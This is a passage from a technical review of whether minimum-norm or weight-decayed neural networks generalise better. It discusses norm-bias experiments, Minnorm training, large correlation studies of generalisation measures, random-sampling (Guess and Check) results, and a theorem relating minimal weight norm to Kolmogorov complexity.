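| CIFAR-100, normalised | ResNet-20 with Fixup | 1.00 | 65.08 | 65.58 | 1.5 |

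Weight decay improved ResNet-18 and DenseNet-40 by 0.6 to 3.4 points, even with data augmentation, which is more than Zhang and colleagues found for Inception with batch normalisation. The learning rate may be one reason, because decay shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step and so does little once $\eta$ is small. Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate by 5% after every pass, while Goldblum and colleagues kept it at its starting value for the first 100 passes.

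Norm-bias outperformed weight decay in ten of the eleven comparisons and tied in the other. Its largest lead, 1.24 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, was more than a third of the gain from using decay rather than none. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that decay's benefits are unlikely to come from small-norm solutions being better.

### What norm-bias rules out

The conclusion is sound but unsurprising for the networks with batch normalisation. Most of their weights are scale-invariant, so holding the norm near a target mainly sets the effective learning rate, and the right target could do this better than weight decay. The eight comparisons with ResNet-18, DenseNet-40 and MobileNetV2 therefore count against the penalty claim, but they can't test whether small weights give better predictions in a network whose output depends on their size.

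The other three comparisons can test the effect of the norm, because they use networks without batch normalisation. These are the fully connected network and ResNet-20 with Fixup, a way of setting the starting weights that lets a network with skip connections train without batch normalisation. After training on CIFAR-10, the Fixup network had an average norm of 24.51 with decay and 31.62 with norm-bias, almost exactly the norm-bias target of $\sqrt{1000}$. The norm was 29% larger with norm-bias, and accuracy was 91.55% instead of 91.42%, a lead of about 1.6 standard errors. Norm-bias had a weak lead in each of the three comparisons, and the pooled lead is about 2.7 standard errors. This suggests that a moderately larger norm did no harm in these networks and may have helped a little. Goldblum and colleagues go further and write that the result "refutes the theory that small-norm parameters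 generalize better".

There are several reasons not to go that far. The target came from a network trained with decay, so norm-bias tests a norm only somewhat above the one decay produces. If a network without a penalty would have ended far above the target, norm-bias also shrank the weights, but less than decay did. The best result would then come from moderate shrinkage. Similarly, in ridge regression, too strong a penalty makes predictions worse even when a weaker one helps.

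Goldblum and colleagues also took the weight-decay coefficients from the original papers for each network, but chose the norm-bias target themselves for each network and data set. For ResNet-18, their norm-bias strength of 0.005 is ten times the decay of 0.0005 that they call standard. A search over decay strengths could have closed some of the gaps, particularly those of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

The claim that minimum-norm solutions generalise better compares networks that fit their training data exactly, but Goldblum and colleagues report test accuracy without checking whether each network fitted its training images. If the networks trained with weight decay fitted less closely than those trained with norm-bias, that could explain the difference in accuracy. Part of the gap between the norms, 24.51 and 31.62, could also come from imbalance between layers, in which case the networks' functions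 would differ less than the gap implies.

The Fixup network without decay scored 10.00% on CIFAR-10 and 1.00% on CIFAR-100 in every run, the same as always guessing one class out of ten or 100. The network failed to train, so its score does not measure how well an unpenalised exact fit predicts. The 81-point gap between decay and no decay shows that decay was necessary for training under these settings, perhaps because the learning rate was too high without it.

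Goldblum and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with negative weight decay, which made the weight norm grow enormously throughout training. The network still scored above 90%, an accuracy they describe as suboptimal. They considered this uninformative about minimum-norm solutions, but it does illustrate how little the raw norm means in a network with batch normalisation.

### Norm targets in newer experiments

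Loshchilov (2023), in *Weight Norm Control*, made a closely related proposal for adaptive optimisers. Decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW, pulls the weight norm towards zero, which Loshchilov treats as one possible target among many. Any norm that an AdamW run reaches could be set as the explicit target of another run. According to Apte, other researchers have proposed removing decay and keeping the weights on a sphere of fixed radius.

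Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, tested whether the late fall in weight norm under ordinary weight decay is useful. Chou trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 30, 60, 90, 150 and 300 passes, with three runs per setting. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with the architecture that language models use. Under AdamW the weights shrink late in training. AdamC, a version that lowers the decay strength in proportion to the learning rate (Defazio's rule), keeps the norm steadier.

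The accuracy of AdamW and AdamC differed by at most 0.18 percentage points at any training length, and each was ahead at some lengths. After 300 passes, AdamW scored 79.73% and AdamC 79.70%. On this evidence, the late fall in norm under AdamW had no visible effect on accuracy, although Chou notes that the AdamC runs had not reached a steady norm after 300 passes.

Chou repeated the test with Scion, an optimiser that fixes the size of each layer's update, and this time the norm settled. Ordinary Scion, whose weights shrink late in training, beat the constant-norm version at all five training lengths, but only by 0.07 to 0.24 points. Chou then gradually lowered the squared target norm during training to a half, a quarter or an eighth of its starting value. This matched ordinary Scion in all but the shortest runs. In an earlier search over four constant targets, neither the largest nor the smallest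 did best. So a falling norm may help slightly in this network, but the best norm isn't the smallest available.

All of these runs used some decay, so they compare different norms rather than decay with no decay. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) also varied the strength of decay in vision transformers, from 0.05 to 0.6, and trained them with 10% of the labels wrong. Stronger decay tended to sharpen the separation between weight directions that respond to memorised images and those that respond to correctly labelled ones. The separation jumped near a decay of 0.3, the value used in the original vision-transformer paper. This is evidence that decay changes how a network stores the images it memorises, but it doesn't show that the change improves accuracy on new images.

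### Minimising the norm under an exact fit

Weight decay and norm-bias both add a term that competes with the training loss. Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018), in *Minnorm training*, instead made the exact fit a condition and minimised the norm subject to it:

$$\min \sum_l \|W_l\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y_i = y_i \ \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $\hat y_i$ is the network's output. This is the definition of a minimum-norm solution turned into a training method. To enforce the condition, each example gets its own multiplier $\alpha_i$, and training looks for a balance point of

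$$\tfrac12\sum_l \|W_l\|^2 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2.$$

Training alternates between two updates. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower this expression, and then each multiplier changes by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i + s\,(y_i - \hat y_i).$$

Each multiplier keeps changing while its example has an error, which pushes the weights harder to fit that example. The multipliers stop changing once every example fits. The last term, with strength $\rho$, damps oscillations and is zero when the fit is exact.

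In the two-weight example, the Minnorm updates balance when the weights equal the multiplier times the training input, $\alpha\,(1,2)$. An exact fit needs $\alpha = 1$, which gives the minimum-norm solution $(1,2)$. Plain gradient descent from $(6,-3)$ stopped at $(7,-1)$ instead. Under the Minnorm updates, the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the input decays to zero, so the starting point doesn't matter.

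Minnorm also avoids a trade-off in ordinary weight decay, where stronger decay balances the weights faster but fits the data less exactly. Bansal and colleagues analyse a chain $\hat y = w_2 w_1 x$ with $x = y = 1$, where the minimum-norm fit has weights of equal size. With a decay strength of 0.05, the chain ends with an output of 0.95 instead of 1, and the imbalance between the squared weights shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in about $10/\eta$ steps. With a strength of 0.005, the output is 0.995, but the same shrinkage takes $100/\eta$ steps. Minnorm achieves the same shrinkage in about $0.5/\eta$ steps and ends at an exact fit.

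For classification, the condition changes to $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$, as in the maximum-margin problem, and the multipliers cannot be negative. With ten classes, each image has one condition per class. Images that exceed the required margin in every condition end with multipliers of zero. In the MNIST experiment, about 90% of the training images had multipliers of zero after 30 passes.

That experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 800 ReLU units and 50,000 training images. Bansal and colleagues used 10,000 separate validation images to choose the stopping time and, for methods with decay, the decay strength. They averaged ten runs per method. "Full batch" means every update used all the training images. The errors are percentages.

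| Method | Training error | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0008 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| SGD with weight decay | 0.0136 | 1.55 | 1.74 |
| Minnorm, full batch | 0 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Minnorm, small batches | 0 | 1.42 | 1.46 |

Minnorm found exact fits with much smaller norms than SGD and had the lowest test error. This result supports the claim that minimum-norm solutions generalise better, and it tests the claim more directly than any of the CIFAR experiments, because SGD and Minnorm both fitted nearly every training image and the network had no normalisation layers, which would have made the norm meaningless.

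It is less clear how strongly this result favours minimum-norm solutions. The gap between 1.82% and 1.46% is 36 test images out of 10,000, and Bansal and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 0.06 points for each average. The advantage over decay also depends partly on which images they used. Decay and full-batch Minnorm had nearly the same error on the validation images, at 1.55% and 1.56%, and differed only on the test images. The small-batch version was better than decay on both sets, by 0.13 and 0.28 points.

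Minnorm also replaces the usual classification loss with a requirement that every score reach 1, similar to a support vector machine. Once an image meets this requirement, its multiplier can fall to zero and the image stops influencing the weights, whereas cross-entropy training keeps using every image to raise the scores. Some of the gain could come from this change of objective rather than from the norm term. Training a network with the same score requirement but without the norm term would separate the two effects.

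MNIST also suited the method because it has few wrong labels. Bansal and colleagues warn that ordinary training may be preferable when labels are noisy, since Minnorm must fit every wrong label. They ran no image test on a convolutional network or on any data set harder than MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight decay added only 0.07 points to Goldblum and colleagues' fully connected network, within the noise, so the advantage of small weights may not carry over even to similar networks on harder images.

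### Why a penalty test can mislead

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) argues against judging a measure such as the norm by adding it to the training objective, partly because the extra term can make the objective harder to optimise. If training then fails to lower the measure, the test does not show whether a lower value would have improved generalisation.

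Something similar happened in Hernández-García and König's runs of WRN with most of its batch normalisation removed. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the network had a norm of 122.6 and an accuracy of 89.30% with weight decay and dropout, and a norm of 122.5 and an accuracy of 89.38% with dropout alone. Because weight decay barely changed the norm, the similar accuracies are not evidence that the norm is unimportant.

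Their other reason is that nobody can switch off the optimiser's implicit bias. A penalty may appear useless because training already lowers the measure without it, as in the two-weight example with the true rule $(1,2)$. This could also explain why weight decay had little effect on the small Inception network, although batch normalisation is a more likely explanation there.

Both warnings are about penalties that seem not to work, but results from a penalty that does work can also be misleading, because the penalty changes the effective learning rate, how closely the network fits its labels, or whether training succeeds at all. Weight decay added 7.4 points on ImageNet, but the network also fit its labels less closely. The Fixup network rose from 10.00% to 91.42% because the penalty rescued a failed run. To avoid some of these problems, Jiang and colleagues measured norms and generalisation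 gaps across more than 10,000 trained networks instead of adding each measure as a penalty.

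## Norms and test error across large collections of networks

Researchers can also test the merit claim without adding a penalty. They train many networks that fit their data, measure the norm of each, and check whether those with smaller norms have smaller generalisation gaps. Smaller norms go with smaller gaps only slightly more often than chance, and some norm measures rank most pairs of networks in the wrong order.

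### Norm-based bounds

Many of the measures in these studies come from theorems that limit a network's test error in terms of the norms of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, write out a typical one for a network with $d$ layers of $h$ units and $n$ training examples. Call an example safe if the score of its correct class exceeds every other score by more than $\gamma$. With high probability, the test error is at most the share of training examples that are not safe, plus a term of the order of

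$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\; s_1 s_2\cdots s_d\;\sqrt{\left(\frac{m_1}{s_1}\right)^2+\dots+\left(\frac{m_d}{s_d}\right)^2}.$$

Here $B$ is the greatest length of an input, and $m_k$ is the distance training moved the weights of layer $k$. The spectral norm $s_k$ is the largest singular value of that layer's trained weights, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input.

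If a network has five layers of 1,024 units, each with a spectral norm of 2 and weights that moved a distance of 2 during training, then with 10,000 examples, inputs of length 10 and $\gamma = 10$, the term is about 114 before constants and logarithms. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Each extra layer doubles the product of spectral norms, because the proof must cover an input that every layer stretches as far as it can.

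Jiang and colleagues point out that almost all existing bounds are vacuous for current networks and data sets, so the proofs of these bounds are not evidence that norms control test error in those settings. A vacuous bound could still rank networks correctly by test error, and correlation studies check whether it does.

A tight bound on test error need not identify what causes the error. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, give the example of the linear classifier with the largest margin. The upper bound on its test error grows with the norm of its weights, but halving the weights after training would lower the bound without changing any prediction. Classes that lie far apart give a small norm and are also easy to predict.

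### Ten thousand convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, depth and width. They tried three values of each, which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Five repetitions and another set trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They computed about 40 measures for the networks.

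Jiang and colleagues stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01, by which point the network classified more than 99% of its training images correctly. If they had stopped after a fixed number of passes instead, some networks would have fitted the training images more closely than others, and training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. All the networks used batch normalisation, which makes the raw norm meaningless, so the researchers folded the normalisation constants into the weights before taking any measurements.

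They scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the larger norm also has the larger generalisation gap, and $\tau$ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. $\tau$ is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an uninformative one and $-1$ for a reversed one.

One influential hyperparameter can inflate $\tau$. A hypothetical measure based only on a network's depth, which ranked networks of equal depth at random, would reach 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated $\tau$ within groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, averaged it over the groups for each hyperparameter, and then averaged over the seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this final average, $\Psi$.

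The third column converts $\tau$ into the percentage of pairs that agree, ignoring ties.

| Measure | $\tau$ | Pairs that agree | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 54 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69 | 0.311 |
| Distance from starting weights | $-0.263$ | 37 | $-0.341$ |
| Bound from product of spectral norms | $-0.537$ | 23 | $-0.434$ |
| Sharpness | 0.400 | 70 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 74 | 0.516 |

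Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can spoil the fit to the training data. The measure in the last row scales the change to each weight by that weight's size. The original sharpness measure also includes the norm of the weights, but Jiang and colleagues saw no significant difference when they removed it. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise of two percentage points gives a $\Psi$ of 0.487.

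The parameter norm is almost uninformative, and the spectral bound ranks more than three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. The path norm, which does not change when ReLU units are rescaled, does much better. The table below breaks these scores down by hyperparameter, giving $\tau$ when each is varied on its own.

| Varied | Parameter norm | Path norm | Spectral bound | Relative sharpness |
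|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.24 | 0.25 | $-0.26$ | 0.57 |
| Dropout | $-0.52$ | 0.27 | $-0.76$ | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.17 | 0.05 | $-0.67$ | 0.76 |
| Optimiser | 0.19 | 0.15 | $-0.13$ | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.12 | 0.34 | $-0.07$ | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.33 | 0.93 | $-0.91$ | 0.82 |
| Width | $-0.17$ | 0.18 | $-0.24$ | 0.27 |

The merit claim compares exact fits of the same network, so the depth and width rows are not relevant to it. Much of the path norm's success comes from depth. Over the other five rows, the path norm averages 0.21 and the parameter norm averages 0.04. The parameter norm does poorly mostly because of dropout, since more dropout usually narrows the gap while the norm grows. With dropout excluded too, the path norm averages 0.20 and the parameter norm 0.18, so the network with the smaller norm has the smaller gap in about 60% of pairs. This weakly supports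 the merit claim.

The weight-decay row is also relevant to the penalty claim. Stronger decay was associated with a smaller gap in about 87% of pairs, but the parameter norm ranked only 56% of those pairs correctly. Decay therefore often narrowed the gap without a corresponding fall in the norm, as one would expect if it works mainly through the effective learning rate.

A hyperparameter that changes both the norm and the generalisation gap can also make them correlate. To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues measured how much knowing which of two networks has the larger norm helps to predict which has the larger gap, when up to two hyperparameters are already known. The score runs from 0 to 1, and they kept the lowest value over all choices of known hyperparameters. The parameter norm scored 0.004, the path norm 0.024 and relative sharpness 0.054, against 0.164 for the true gap with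 noise added. The spectral bound scored 0.036, more than any other norm measure, because the test ignores the direction of the relationship and a measure that reliably ranks networks in the wrong order still gets credit.

*In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021), a smaller follow-up, reports a similar result from 6,720 configurations of one convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with seven optimisers. The Frobenius and spectral norms tracked test accuracy and the generalisation gap less well than the layers' effective rank, and higher effective rank was associated with higher accuracy.

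### When average rankings hide failures

A measure can do well on average even if it fails completely in some settings, so Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the worst case. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, widths, depths and training-set sizes, then compared two settings at a time that differed in one respect. Ten runs of each setting gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs.

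For every measure, they found at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction for all the pairs. This standard is severe, since one bad comparison is enough to fail a measure. But when depth changed, many measures were wrong in most comparisons. Changes of width were hard to judge because the test error barely moved, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out such noise, so their low coefficients for width may partly reflect it.

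Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. Jiang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with relative sharpness at 0.76 and the spectral bound at $-0.67$. Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, which raises the norms, and none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did. How well a norm appears to predict test error therefore depends on which networks the experimenter trains.

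How well a measure predicts generalisation may also depend on the test images. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of study on corrupted and perturbed versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, using three convolutional architectures. Measures that ranked networks well on clean images did not reliably do so on altered ones. The leading individual measures included several based on sharpness and on how strongly the network responds to changes in its input. The paper also lists measures of the optimisation process, of confidence and of statistical fit as useful in some conditions, but it does not list norms. The quantity being predicted is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images, so a network that is poor at both can still appear to generalise well.

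### Bounds that grow with more data

A useful bound on test error should fall as the training set grows, because the test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST with a fully connected network of five layers and 1,024 units per layer. They trained it with SGD, one example at a time, until it classified 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least $\gamma = 10$. As the training set size $n$ grew, the test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$ and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. The bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error therefore falls by about 63% while the bounds become at least 4.8 times as large. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

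This counts against norm-based bounds as an explanation, but it does not contradict the merit claim, which compares fits to the same data. The linear model with uncorrelated features shows the same pattern, even though exact fits with smaller norms are provably better there on average. Adding examples until there are two features per example instead of ten lowers the error of the minimum-norm solution but raises its norm, because a larger data set takes larger weights to fit.

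Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all these bounds. It limits the difference between training and test error for every network in a set at once. Shrinking the set, for example to networks with small norms, can tighten the bound. They shrank it as far as possible, to only the networks that gradient descent produces, all with test error below a small $\epsilon$. For a linear classifier and two kinds of very wide network, they proved that the best possible two-sided bound of this type is still at least $1 - \epsilon$. The learned decision boundaries are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities, and a uniform bound has to allow for the worst pairing of a network and a data set. The proofs cover training without an explicit penalty and leave open whether uniform convergence could work with weight decay.

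### A closer link after normalising the weights

In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) reported a much tighter relation. They took networks with zero training error, divided each layer's weights by the layer's norm, and recalculated the cross-entropy loss. In a ReLU network without biases, this doesn't change any predicted class. After normalising, the test loss of a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 was almost exactly 0.836 times the training loss plus 0.377, with an $R^2$ of 0.9998. In another experiment, with a five-layer network, test loss was higher when the product of layer norms was larger. The architecture and data stayed the same, so this supports the merit claim more directly than most of the correlations above.

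The near-perfect line is less impressive than it looks, because normalised networks have tiny outputs and so their loss is close to $\log 10 \approx 2.303$, the loss from giving all ten classes the same score. At a training loss of 2.303, the fitted line predicts a test loss of 2.302, so it passes almost exactly through the point where both losses equal that of guessing. The reported fit also implies that the test losses varied by only about 0.003 around their mean. Over such a narrow range, the slope mainly shows that the networks keep about 84% of their small advantage over guessing when they move from training images to test images. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a lower normalised loss does not guarantee fewer classification errors, although the two moved roughly together in their experiments.

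The networks differed because Liao and colleagues deliberately made some of them worse, either by training them on partly shuffled labels before the correct ones or by starting them from larger random weights. Jiang and colleagues warn that sets of networks made with random labels can give misleading correlations. Large starting weights can also raise the norm while harming predictions through the part of them that training never changes, as in linear regression. The starting weights would then cause both the higher norm and the higher test loss.

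### Whether gradient descent is needed at all

Researchers have drawn exact fits at random to test whether almost any exact fit predicts well. If so, the selection claim could be true without explaining why networks generalise. The simplest method, Guess and Check, draws random weights from a fixed distribution until a draw fits every training example. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues used it to argue that good predictions come mainly from the architecture. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that exact fits with low test error fill much more of the space of possible weights than exact fits with high test error.

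Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of that result to poor starting weights for SGD. With each method, they produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified the same 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s. With the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used, drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy barely changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its predicted classes.

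The large starting weights made the outputs large, so the loss was tiny as soon as the network classified every image correctly. The gradients then almost vanished, and SGD effectively stopped with small margins. When SGD started from smaller weights, it went on to reach larger margins.

Guessing between two classes would give 50% accuracy, so in this task the architecture alone accounts for the rise to about 83%, and gradient descent for most of the remaining improvement. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks predicted better after SGD but not after random sampling, while deeper networks did worse with both methods. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, as Neyshabur and colleagues had guessed in 2014.

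The evidence that SGD networks generalise better because of their margins is less complete. After one pass over the data, SGD networks had about the same distribution of normalised losses as randomly sampled ones. Among networks with similar normalised losses, those trained with SGD still had higher test accuracy, so something besides the margin, at least as Peleg and Hein measured it, must explain the difference.

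Sampling takes so many attempts that none of these results extend to ordinary training sets. Random guesses match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts and 100 labels once in about $10^{30}$. Peleg and Hein therefore used only a few images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 at a time. With so little data, many different rules fit the examples, so the choice among them probably matters more than it would with 50,000 images.

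In linear models, the test errors of classifiers that fit the training data can be calculated instead of estimated by sampling. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, argued that most of these classifiers predict well. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, show that this result requires the classes to move further apart as the number of features grows. When the separation stays fixed and there are far more features than examples, they prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of exact fits have nearly the same test error. In their numerical comparisons, gradient descent had lower test error than these typical fits over a large range of conditions.

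The minimum-norm fit can have a much lower error than a typical exact fit. Suppose there are ten times as many features as training examples and the centres of the two classes are four standard deviations apart, so that the ideal classifier errs on 2.3% of new cases. Solving Chen and El Alaoui's equations gives the typical exact fit an error of about 40%. The minimum-norm fit to labels of $+1$ and $-1$ has an error of about 16%.

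Results for matrix factorisation are mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that as the width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better at predicting unseen measurements than weights drawn without using the data. Gradient descent is known to recover low-rank matrices in such problems, so they describe this as the first proven case in which gradient descent is needed. They also prove that, for linear networks with suitably normalised random weights, Guess and Check improves with depth until its predictions are perfect. Width and depth probably have different effects because the entries of a product of two very wide random matrices behave like independent numbers, whereas a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one, so a deep network favours low rank before any data are used.

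Random fits can also provably generalise when there are enough examples. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit $n$ examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can express the true rule, the error is at most of the order of $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithms. This is because the large network can contain the small one in so many ways that these copies make up most of the volume of exact fits. For a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, and a true rule of width 10 and depth 3, $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes of the order of $W\epsilon$ under suitable conditions. With 1% of labels wrong and a width of 1,000, that is 10, so the bound is vacuous.

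In December 2025, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi proved a stronger result under stricter assumptions in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*. With enough training examples, a randomly drawn exact fit computes the true rule with probability one. Each example is an equation that the weights must satisfy, and it normally removes one dimension from the set of exact fits. Weights that compute the true rule satisfy every equation, so their set never shrinks. The number of examples needed is at most the number of weights minus the dimension of this set, plus one. If a model has 100 weights and this set has 60 dimensions, 41 examples are enough, because the other exact fits then have at most 59 dimensions.

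For a linear network, this limit depends only on the size of the smallest network that expresses the rule. For non-linear networks, it also grows with the width of the trained network. If the rule needs 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 units and 10 outputs, the limit for a trained network with 1,000 hidden units and 795,010 weights is 17,861 examples. In ordinary linear regression, only one setting of the weights is correct, so the limit is one more than the number of weights and the theorem never applies to an overparameterised model.

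The theorem also requires noise-free labels, smooth units (which excludes ReLU) and a network that can express the true rule exactly. Yoshida and colleagues tested the theorem on small linear networks with Guess and Check, and the results agreed with the limit. Random sampling required too much computation for an image network on MNIST, so they trained 2,000 networks with Adam. A search method without gradients gave similar results, but the main experiment cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser.

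When there are enough training examples for the theorem to apply, nearly all exact fits predict equally well, which leaves no difference among them for a low norm to explain. With fewer examples, the theorem does not show which exact fits predict better. Even with enough examples, it covers almost every exact fit rather than all of them, and the minimum-norm solutions can form a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the minimum-norm solution predicts well.

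## Small weights as a form of simplicity: the theory and the grokking experiments

Low norms are only weakly associated with small generalisation gaps across large collections of trained networks. The strongest theoretical support so far for the claim that minimum-norm solutions generalise better came in November 2026. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that, in one class of networks, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function measures the length of the shortest program for it. If the rules behind real data tend to have short programs, a preference for small weights would favour those rules. The experiments that best fit this idea concern grokking, a sharp rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

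### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language. In addition modulo 97, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, and the full table has $97 \times 97 = 9{,}409$ entries. A program that memorises half of the answers needs about 31,000 bits to store them, because each answer takes $\log_2 97 \approx 6.6$ bits. A program that adds the two numbers and takes the remainder might need a few hundred bits. Both programs fit the stored half exactly, but only the short one gets the other half right.

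Switching to another programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every function.

### Small weights and short programs

Musat's networks are looped transformers. They apply the same block of layers over and over, and they gain one position of working memory at each step, so they can carry out any computation that a computer can. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number $\delta$. For the squared Euclidean norm, the theorem is

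$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\delta^2} \;\sim\; \frac{K}{\log_2 K},$$

where the minimum covers networks of any size that compute the function, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as $K$ grows. Musat proves the same for other $\ell_p$ norms.

The left-hand quantity, $N$, is the squared norm in units of $\delta^2$. A weight of size $\delta$ adds 1 to $N$ and a larger weight adds more, so $N$ is at least the number of non-zero weights.

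One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Units whose incoming weights are all zero do nothing, so we can delete them. A network with $m$ non-zero weights then has at most $m$ useful units, so none of its weight matrices needs more than $m$ rows or columns. The program lists the column of each non-zero weight, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits per weight, along with the rows and values, which take a number of bits proportional to $N$ in total. Adding a fixed-size simulator gives a program of about $N\log_2 N$ bits. $K$ cannot exceed this length, so $N$ is at least about $K/\log_2 K$.

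The other half stores a program in a network. A weight's value can hold only a few bits, because the precision is fixed, but its position can hold many. Musat therefore encodes a program of $n$ bits in the positions of the non-zero entries of a square matrix, all of which equal $\delta$. A matrix with $b$ rows and columns and $k$ non-zero entries has at least $(b^2/k)^k$ possible patterns, which is enough for $k\log_2(b^2/k)$ bits. With $b$ about $n/(\log_2 n)^2$, the $n$ bits need only about $n/\log_2 n$ non-zero weights when $n$ is very large. Two counters read the matrix back by stepping through its rows and columns. The number of weights they need is proportional to $b$, which becomes negligible compared with $k$ as $n$ grows. A fixed part of the network then runs the program.

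The two halves agree on the leading term, including its constant, which is unusual for results of this kind, but they are close only for very large programs. For a program of a million bits, the limit $K/\log_2 K$ is about 50,000, while Musat's construction uses about 375,000 weights. The construction comes within a factor of two of the limit only when programs reach about 13 trillion bits. A better construction might close the gap at smaller sizes, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a close match at the size of ordinary tasks.

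Fixed precision also means that, in the limit, minimising the norm amounts to minimising the number of non-zero weights, because nearly all of those in the smallest network have size $\delta$. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, often favours more non-zero weights. If a model has 100 copies of a feature, replacing one weight of 1 with 100 weights of 0.01 makes the same predictions and cuts the squared norm from 1 to 0.01. Benign overfitting in linear regression relies on dividing the noise among many tiny weights in this way. Musat's networks can split a weight only until the pieces reach $\delta$.

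### What the theorem implies for prediction

Musat also derives a limit on test error. If a looped network fits $n$ examples exactly and halts on every input, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ its error rate on new examples is below

$$\frac{N\log_2 N + C N + \ln(1/\epsilon)}{n}$$

for some constant $C$. The reasoning is that few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them fits $n$ examples by luck. With $N = 1{,}000$ and 50,000 examples, the first term is about 0.20. With 124 million non-zero weights, as many as the small GPT-2 has parameters, it falls below 1 only after more than three billion examples. Like Bartlett's bound of 1996, this is an upper limit, so it does not rank two exact fits by their norms.

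Musat also shows that if the strength of the training penalty suits the complexity of the task, the global optimum of the penalised problem compresses the data almost as well as the ideal trade-off between fit and program length. The result applies only to this optimum. Musat does not analyse training, and because no algorithm can compute $K$, no training method is guaranteed to find the smallest network for every task.

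Unlike minimising the norm, drawing weights at random does not favour short programs, at least in Musat's setting. If we draw every weight of a looped network independently from the same distribution, then as the network grows, either almost none of the sampled networks have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. Drawing random weights, as in the Guess and Check experiments, is therefore no substitute for minimising the norm in these networks.

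### Small circuits instead of short programs

Most networks in use are not looped. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) proves a related result for networks with skip connections and real-valued weights. The result uses circuit size instead of program length. Circuit size is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate a function to within an error $\epsilon$.

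Jacot's measure of a network's complexity is not the Euclidean norm. In its simplest form it is

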